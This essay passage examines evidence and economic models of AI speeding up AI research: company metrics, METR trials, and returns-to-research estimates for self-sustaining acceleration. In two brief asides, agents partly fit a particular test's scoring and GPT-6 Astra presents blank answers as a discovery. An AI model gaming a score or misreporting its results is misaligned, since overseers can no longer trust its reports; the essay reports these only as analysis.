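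A commenter on Redwood Research's blog sees a deeper problem with any figure for the fraction of work that AI does, because AI changes what work a company takes on. Anthropic's July records must include tasks that staff started only because an agent could do them easily. Those are the tasks Claude is most likely to lead, so they raise its share even if people's original work has changed little.

The 26% also implies a smaller gain in speed than it may seem to. Suppose the index weighted each task by the time people used to spend on it, and the work Claude led now took them no time. The same research would then take 74% as long, making researchers 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work on which Claude collaborates, roughly two thirds of the total.

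The levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. The title refers to O\*NET, a standard database that economists use to break jobs into tasks. Epoch's staff describe the list as a first attempt based on reading and brainstorming. OpenAI has used the same list for its own figures.

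### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI published its measurements when it announced its automated research intern, eleven days before Anthropic published its own. OpenAI's definition of such an intern allows for human direction, so a system that often needs help can qualify. In the six months before the announcement, a person had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

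That proportion covers only the successes. If agents succeeded at four in ten such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than two in ten without help. OpenAI also used an AI system to decide whether each attempt had succeeded, and left out attempts with unclear outcomes. Research often ends in an ambiguous result, and such research is hard, so the published success rates probably cover the easier part of the work.

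OpenAI reports that its research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than people's working time. But one agent running around the clock logs three eight-hour workdays a day, whether or not it achieves anything. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Use is also very uneven. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

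OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch's six groups of tasks: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output in every group grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. The company measured output in tokens, which may understate agents' influence on planning, because a suggestion that changes a project's direction may take one sentence, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

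Some of the most convincing evidence is that OpenAI's researchers seem to ask their colleagues for help less often. Fewer of them now post in the main internal channel for technical help, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved their questions to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. These researchers had no reason to make AI look good, and they evidently found the agents' answers good enough to get their work done.

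Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data much more sceptically. In September he judged that performance on the company's real research tasks was flat, despite rapid gains on benchmarks. OpenAI wrote that success rates "generally increased" across several levels of difficulty over the same period, from January to July. It later estimated that success on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled to 46% by October, which is hard to reconcile with flat performance.

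The choice of tasks could distort the trend in either direction. As researchers come to trust agents, they may hand over harder tasks, which would hold success rates down even as the agents improved. They may also learn which tasks agents cannot do and stop assigning them, which would raise success rates even if the agents stayed the same. Naam's stronger point is that, even after a year of fast improvement, agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person a morning, so they are a long way from running a research programme.

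### How much faster are the researchers?

Most published figures for how much AI speeds up researchers come from the researchers' own estimates. In an early survey, Anthropic staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and said it made them 50% more productive. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their answers.

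METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and based partly on a staff survey. The reviewers concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. They also cited earlier METR research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work.

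In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of 16 experienced open-source developers doing 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

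The trial used AI tools from early 2025, and its developers knew their code so well that an AI system could add little to their knowledge. It is out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers. But the mismatch it found between how fast people felt and how fast they worked may persist, and nobody has shown that staff at AI companies judge their own speed any better.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more people, and reported the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thought both figures were probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where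 AI would have helped most, and METR decided to redesign it.

Trials of this kind get harder to run as AI gets better, because they need people who are willing to work without it. The best substitute so far is to follow people as they take up the tools. He and colleagues did this and cautiously estimated a gain of 46%, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. No outside experiment supports a gain as large as fourfold, but both figures could be right, because the company He and colleagues studied was not an AI laboratory and its developers did not have access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

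### Research with a score and research without one

Other tests give AI a research task and examine the result. Anthropic's own tests show that agents can do well when a problem has a clear score. The company asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much waste the original code contained, so a 52-fold speedup on this test doesn't imply the same gain in real training.

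In April 2026 the company published a longer test of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which suggests they had partly learned what worked in this particular test.

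In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have found the answers on the internet. The agents did all the engineering, which would have been remarkable two years earlier, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Rerunning one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

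Two case studies are too few to give a failure rate, and the authors may have judged a different answer harshly after spending months on their own. Newer models have also overtaken both of those tested. But the authors were judging what a research leader has to judge, which is whether the result answers the question and is worth believing. An agent with a score can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever raises it. Without a score, it has to decide for itself when a finding means something. Epoch's staff saw the same weakness in judgment when GPT-6 Astra presented its own blank answers as a discovery.

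Chan and colleagues mention an automated pipeline that proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the AI or the person had made the better choice. That model chose the AI 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

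Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A model with this record would be a useful adviser to someone who is stuck, but replacing the researcher with it would make more decisions worse than better unless bad turns were much more common than good ones. The improvement over five months matters more for forecasts, because it suggests that judgement also improves as models do, at least on small decisions within a project that someone else chose.

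### Has progress doubled?

Measuring the speed of AI progress avoids most of these difficulties, because it is based on the resulting models. It is harder to work out why those models are improving faster.

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to see whether progress is speeding up. It found a speedup in spring 2026, with Mythos Preview, but *Over eight months of progress in two* shows that its size depends heavily on when the faster growth is assumed to have begun. If it began with Opus 4.5, the index went from rising 15.5 points a year to 28.8, which is 1.86 times as fast. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, the rate went from 15.7 to 67.4, which is 4.28 times as fast. The larger estimate depends on a two-month gap and one unusually good model.

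Anthropic estimated at that point that doubling its rate of progress would take a gain in staff productivity roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed, and it did not conclude that AI had caused a doubling. Two later estimates are closer to a doubling, though neither amounts to a claim that one has happened. According to Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks. In its system card for a smaller Haiku model, it put the speed-up at about 1.7 times.

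On 5 November, METR published the results of its own investigation at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also thought that AI's work on AI research had probably caused most of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, without that help the models would have been improving less than 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier period.

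In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Yet METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration in the autumn, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The team's finding of substantial acceleration deserves some extra trust because it contradicted their expectations. Mowshowitz was unimpressed by their surprise because the companies had been reporting much the same thing for months. Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

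Whether the result is believable depends on how much faster researchers have to work for AI progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that they would have to work about five times as fast, and puts the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. The assumptions in the invented example above give about 18. Anthropic's spring estimate implied about 40, ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported.

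The low end fits METR's finding fairly well. If researchers were four times as fast in March and have gained since, Redwood's writer would predict roughly a doubling by October. At the high end, the finding makes no sense, since nobody claims that Anthropic's researchers work 40 times as fast. So either Anthropic's spring estimate was much too cautious, or METR has credited AI with acceleration that came from elsewhere.

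The acceleration could have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of 90%, to April 2024, when AI systems were doing very little AI research. It roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. This suggests that a new training method can nearly double the pace without much AI research being done by AI, and another new method could have done so in late 2025. More computing power and a larger staff would also help.

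METR's investigators saw internal data that might separate these causes. Readers can't see much of it, because Anthropic redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. So the best outside measurement of AI's effect on AI progress is a judgement by people with good access and no obvious reason to exaggerate.

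### What outsiders would need to measure

The companies' figures are most useful for following change over time. Even if the true share in August was 15% or 35%, a rise from under 1% to 26% in half a year is too large to be explained by a lenient judge, unless the judge became much more lenient over that period. Comparisons between companies are much weaker because each company reports different things. Anthropic reports lines of code and levels of automation, OpenAI reports success rates and running time, and Google, in a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, says only that AI is used "to different degrees" in almost all its technical work.

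Companies cannot observe what their researchers would have achieved without AI, and self-reported figures cannot show it either. A trial could, but METR found that people are reluctant to give up the tools. A company could instead randomly assign teams different amounts of computing for their agents and compare how much each team's work improved the next model. No one would have to work without AI, and the experiment would measure contribution to progress instead of lines of code. The laboratories have the data and staff to run such an experiment, but none of the published figures comes from one.

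Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Without these amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether faster progress came from agents or from a larger computing budget. Chan and colleagues report that existing AI transparency laws either do not properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which measurements companies must report. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should have to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly.

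Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Several groups could then repeat METR's work and perhaps disagree with it. But METR already had unusually deep access, and it lacked permission to publish. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard measurements to governments and outside auditors, who could examine evidence that companies have good commercial reasons to keep from rivals.

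## Can faster AI research sustain itself?

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the leading AI companies have also been adding people and chips very quickly. If AI progress could sustain itself, it would keep speeding up even if the companies stopped adding either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this "self-sustaining acceleration". They avoid "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in several senses.

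Better AI supplies more research labour, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Whether this kind of loop keeps going depends on which effect is stronger.

### The condition, step by step

Most calculations start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. When the model is applied to AI, *A* usually stands for the quality of AI software. *A* doubles when better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with half the computing power.

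If AI can do every task in AI research and the company has a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of its software lets it run twice as many automated researchers. Research labour is therefore proportional to software efficiency, *A*.

Doubling the number of researchers may not double the speed of progress, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The model represents this with a number, λ. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast.

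Ideas also get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated passages from training text, an easy gain that the field can make only once. A second number, β, measures how steeply the difficulty rises. Each time *A* doubles, a research staff of constant size improves the software at a percentage rate 2^β times lower. Together these give:

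growth rate of *A* = constant × (research labour)^λ ÷ *A*^β

Because research labour is proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). The growth rate rises with each improvement if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually use the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more research labour than the next round requires.

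If no effort is duplicated, λ is 1 and β is 1/r, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency that Chan and colleagues use. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Growth rate after one doubling, compared with before | Time for ten doublings |
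|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | About 9 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 2 years 4 months |
| 1.9 | 1.39 | 1 year 3 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. A value slightly above 1 would not feel like an explosion for some time. At r = 1.2, acceleration is slow at first, and the eleventh doubling still takes about six weeks. At r = 0.8, progress continues under full automation, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

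If r stayed above 1 forever, *A* would become infinite in a finite time, about three and a half years for r = 1.2. That cannot happen, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much improvement is possible before it does.

### Estimates from past progress

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with the growth of software efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so only the language-model interval lies entirely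 above 1.

From these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if r stayed the same and nothing else got in the way. They use a λ of 1.40, the average of the three estimates, which means doubling the researchers would multiply the speed of progress by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speedup would take closer to two years.

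A bigger problem with the data is that papers on language models leave out some of the research that improves them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore think the true returns may be higher than their estimates. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so if it were included, the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort.

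But computing power grew rapidly over the same years, which biases the estimates upward, so r would be lower if companies stopped adding chips.

Computer chess is a useful comparison because researchers can track the strength of chess programs year by year, whereas for language models they have only an average rate of improvement. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 0.83 for chess, with an interval from about 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs are very different from language models, but the central estimate is below 1 in the area with the best data, which casts some doubt on the explosion hypothesis.

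The model may also fail when research speeds up dramatically. Jones designed it for whole economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. If a company could hire infinitely many researchers, the model would predict infinite progress immediately, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It also treats a smarter researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

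### When people still do part of the work

The calculation above assumes full automation, but AI companies are only part of the way there. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, instead modelled AI research as many different tasks. AI can do some of them and only people can do the others, but the company needs all of them done.

In this model AI can improve in two ways. It can learn to do more kinds of task, which Tadepalli calls capability, or use fewer resources for tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency. His use of these words is unusual, because an AI that writes better code with the same resources counts as more efficient. He shows that a software-driven explosion can happen only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough.

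Because the company's stock of chips is fixed, it can get more AI labour only by improving efficiency. If capability doesn't improve too, the growing supply of AI labour can do only the same set of tasks, and the remaining tasks have to wait for people to do them. Greater capability lets AI do more tasks, but without efficiency gains the same amount of AI labour has to cover them all.

The strength of the bottleneck depends on how well a team can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. Economists measure this with σ. If σ is 0, research needs each kind of work in fixed proportions, and as σ approaches 1, shortages matter less. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, because nobody has measured σ for AI research.

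However much AI labour a company has, its research output can be at most this many times what its human staff could produce alone:

1 ÷ (share of tasks that only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.61, the exponent is about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is 2^2.56, or about 6. If it can do 80%, the limit is 5^2.56, or about 62. The next table also uses Tadepalli's full formula to show the effect of a limited amount of AI labour. Its first column compares the AI labour with the human staff's, and the other two show total research as a multiple of what the staff could do without AI.

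| Amount of AI labour | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 80% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human staff | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 100 times the human staff | 5.5 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 62 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a laboratory gains little by increasing its AI labour from 10 to 100 times its human labour, because the tasks left to people already limit its output. When AI can do 80%, the same increase more than triples research output. With 10 times as much AI labour as human labour, a laboratory could not produce more than 11 times what its people would produce alone, even if AI could do every task.

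These limits are very sensitive to σ. When σ is 0, they are 2 and 5, as under Amdahl's law. When it is 0.83, the highest value Tadepalli considers, they are about 59 and 13,000. Using the 6-fold or 62-fold figure as a forecast therefore means relying on a value of σ borrowed from research on other parts of the economy.

The percentages in Tadepalli's model also differ from those that AI companies publish, such as Anthropic's 80% of merged code or the 26% of its research work that Claude leads. His refer to the share of tasks that AI can complete without people, weighted by the human working time the tasks need. He considered using Anthropic's list of tasks to measure this share, but the company has published only totals, not the ratings for each task.

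### Is AI improving fast enough in both ways?

Without that information, Tadepalli estimated each kind of improvement from past trends. Both of his figures have to exceed 1 for an explosion.

For efficiency, he compared how fast AI becomes cheaper for a fixed standard of work, about 2.5 times a year, with how fast research staff at AI companies grows, about 2.4 times a year. The ratio of their logarithms, which gives the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research staff, is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research staff makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going.

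For capability, he used METR's time horizons. He assumed that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He then used the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. He attributed 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to computing power. The result is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

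The capability estimate rests on a weak assumption, even though it looks comfortable. The Center for AI Safety found that the length of a freelance project was a poor predictor of whether an agent could complete it. Tadepalli uses his curve only to estimate how fast the human share of the work shrinks, but it also implies how large that share is. At a horizon of one working week, which recent models have reportedly reached, people would do only about 4% of the work, measured in hours. No AI company reports a share anywhere near that low. The curve probably gives such a low figure because METR's tasks are shorter and tidier than real research projects. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours.

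Even so, one pessimistic assumption alone does not make capability the obstacle. If Tadepalli uses his lowest estimate of how quickly longer horizons automate the remaining work, the capability figure falls from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has nearly the same effect. The figure falls to about 0.5 only if he makes both changes.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of assumptions from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. An explosion followed in 49% of them. In 37%, only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7% neither did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges himself and the data come from the past.

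The simulations are more informative about which inputs the uncertainty comes from. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Starting from his central estimates, lowering the returns on efficiency by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

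His model also treats AI that becomes much better than the best people at choosing research directions as only an efficiency gain on that task, which could understate its effect. It could err in the other direction by including the computing power that runs AI researchers but none for their experiments.

### Experiments need chips too

Ho and Whitfill calculated how much a shortage of chips for experiments could lower r. They estimated from OpenAI's 2024 budget that computing power accounted for about two thirds of research spending. If people and computing power combine in the way economists most often assume, so that a shortage of one slows progress without stopping it, holding computing power fixed cuts r to a third of its value. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to 0.6, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1.

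One reply is that better software reduces the compute needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments each time *A* doubles, then the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of researchers, and r does not need to be cut. Chan and colleagues list experiments that need less compute as one possible way around the bottleneck.

Whether the reply works depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose an experiment is useful only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as the largest training run. Better software lets a company train a better model with the same computing power, but each useful experiment still needs at least 1% of that amount. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore can't run more of these experiments, however good its software becomes.

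*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. On its scale, 0 means not at all and values above 1 mean that neither is a strict bottleneck. The estimate was 2.58 when Whitfill and Wu counted all research computing power, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted only how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. The first estimate supports an intelligence explosion and the second rules it out, so the conclusion depends on how computing power is measured.

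Researchers can already use very small models to predict how some results will change with size, and automated researchers might get better at it. But some methods help large models much more than small ones, so a test on a small model could miss them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The company clearly values experiments, but the figure does not show how large those experiments had to be.

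A compute bottleneck might limit the speed of progress and still allow a very large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula from economics in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about 12 days. The bottleneck objection is much stronger if the true limit is 2-fold or 3-fold, and the essay quotes Epoch AI as saying that there is no good estimate of the number that determines the limit.

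### Training runs and data

Training runs of three months or more also limit the pace of the loop. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could continue training an existing model, or use efficiency gains to train a model of the same ability in less time. With a tenfold gain, a 90-day run would take nine days. But the company could not also use that gain to make the model better.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who expects scaling to slow, analysed these delays mathematically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). AI capability can grow towards infinity as a definite date approaches only if the "generation time", his term for how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. The models of Jones and Tadepalli leave out this constraint because each improvement in them immediately helps to produce the next.

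Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations make software 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times as efficient, with the factor continuing to double. Software would be 1,024 times as efficient after a year and about 69 billion times after two. Chips could not support such gains for long, but a fixed delay between generations rules out only the most extreme explosion. A three-month delay is a much better argument against superintelligence arriving in a week than against several years of progress happening in one year.

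A lack of data could also stop faster AI research from sustaining itself. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to give useful examples to systems more capable than they are. Models can fill the gap with data they generate themselves where a computer can check the answers, which is possible in much of AI research but far less of biology.

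AI might therefore become superhuman at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model. In it, the loop needs only the "narrow" abilities that help find better algorithms, so it could keep accelerating even if the "broad" abilities that matter to the rest of the economy did not.

Ho and Whitfill say that if most past software progress came from better data, an explosion might be less likely. They add that this is not certain, because AI can also improve data by filtering it, checking it and writing more varied problems. Companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on data, so outsiders cannot tell how important it has been.

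### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop directly instead of assuming full automation. In this loop, more research effort produces better software, better software produces more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. If a 1% increase in research effort leads, through these steps, to a further increase of more than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself.

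They estimate that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so 1% more research effort eventually produces about 1% better software. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where 1% better software is worth about 0.065 points. For faster research to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least 1%, so a full point has to raise it by at least about 15%.

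The economists estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on what AI companies have reported about how much AI helps their engineers. On these numbers, an initial 1% improvement leads to further improvements of about 0.6%, then 0.35%, and so on. Even a loop this weak makes software progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would be from growth in people and chips alone. But if that growth stopped, progress would eventually slow.

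The economists call this a rough calculation and say the return has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), describe it as "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One weakness of the 9% figure is that it depends on staff estimating their own productivity. The paper also offers a way to calculate it from what companies pay for AI. The available evidence suggests that one more point on the index is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If AI labour accounted for a tenth of a company's research spending, an extra point would add only about 1.5% to 3% to its research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, the company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI agents. No company publishes this share, but the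 economists think it is still low.

This method could be wrong too. It assumes that companies spend money where it does the most good, and it uses 2023 estimates of how capability trades off against the number of AI researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it has probably not yet found the best way to divide its spending. Still, the two methods give very different answers, and the less favourable one does not depend on people's impressions of their own speed.

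Cunningham and his colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which the loop accelerates for a while and then stops. AI is likely to help most with work whose results people can check quickly, such as making models cheaper to run. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, and further progress has to come from the other process. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a piece of software uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast.

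Revenue and investment could also help sustain the loop. Better models bring in more of both, which AI companies spend on chips and data to build still better models. This is already happening at the leading companies, but it works more slowly than the software loop. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports a calculation in which automating just 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth, assuming that the tasks people still do never hold up the rest. If they do, growth fades unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough to compensate, much as in Tadepalli's model.

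### Which assumptions decide the answer

The studies use different measures, but each has a figure that must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. In the table, changing a single assumption moves each figure across that threshold. The baseline figures for language models and for Tadepalli's estimate come from the studies, and the others are derived from numbers in the studies.

| Estimate | Assumption | Figure that must exceed 1 |
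|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Full automation, with no shortage of computing power | 1.89 |
| | Fixed computing power slows research | 0.63 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | Average of four estimates of progress | 1.07 |
| | Only the estimate from the cost of running open models | 1.36 |
| | Research effort includes computing power for experiments | 0.80 |
| | Only improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.10 |
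| Cunningham and colleagues, loop in 2026 | Software improves 3 times a year | 0.59 |
| | Software improves 10 times a year | 1.23 |

The last row uses one of several published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The estimate of a threefold improvement covers only pre-training, while the tenfold one covers the whole process of building a model. If the higher figure is right and research effort has grown as they assume, the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. But research effort may have grown faster, especially since companies began running many agents, which would mean lower returns.

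The lowest figure in the table comes from a study that retrained older models with and without particular inventions. It found that AI software became about 6,900 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose value depends on scale made it 2,700 times as efficient, and the rest multiplied that by only 2.6. The transformer, for instance, helps a lot when a company has a great deal of computing power and fairly little when it doesn't. Many of the best ideas of the past decade would have helped much less if laboratories had kept the chips they had in 2012.

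That probably makes 0.10 too pessimistic for a laboratory that stopped buying chips today. It would still have an enormous stock, and could look for methods that work well with that much computing power. It would lose only the ideas that need more than it has. Nobody knows how many of the remaining good ideas that includes, but the answer matters more than small differences in r, because it helps determine how much progress a company can make without more chips. The amount of computing power a useful experiment needs matters for the same reason.

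Past data cannot settle the question, because every leading company has been adding chips while improving its software, and none has a commercial reason to stop. The works that rely on those data are also not independent of one another. Whitfill is an author of three of them, and Tadepalli takes several of his inputs from the same small group of researchers.

Ho and Whitfill want laboratories to vary researchers' computing budgets at random and to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough chips to run these experiments at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

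## Do better AI systems bring fast change elsewhere?

Even if faster AI research does sustain itself, the rest of the economy will change quickly only if AI systems also become good at other kinds of work and firms put those abilities to use. AI researchers have expected a long delay between ability and use. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, the researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording can shift answers to such questions by 10 to 15 years, which explains only a small part of the 69-year gap.

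### Does skill at AI research carry over?

In *AI 2027*, AI that has automated research soon becomes far better than people at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this step would be slow, because nobody gets good at solving problems without problems to practise on, and most of those come from the outside world. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. He argues that if a laboratory improved its models against its own tests, their scores would rise much faster than their skill outside the laboratory.

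He starts by noting that today's models have uneven abilities. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses, which suggests to him that models become good at whatever they are trained on. Companies supply much of this training one exercise at a time. At Mechanize, which builds training exercises, an engineer spends about a week on an exercise to correct one failure in a leading model.

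Programmers have put their work on the internet, so a model that learns to predict code also learns to write it. For most other jobs, the internet has advice and commentary but no record of people doing the work. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Claude writes compelling strategy advice for the card game Dominion but is not very good at playing it.

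AI researchers might try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts they could tell whether the simulation had worked. Even in programming, the people who maintain the software behind the SWE-bench test would reject almost half of the fixes that AI graders accept. Drawing on the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, he also argues that whether a product is good depends partly on what millions of customers choose, which no simulation can reveal before the product is on sale.

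People often observe that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. Reed goes further, arguing that even perfect checking would not be enough without training tasks.

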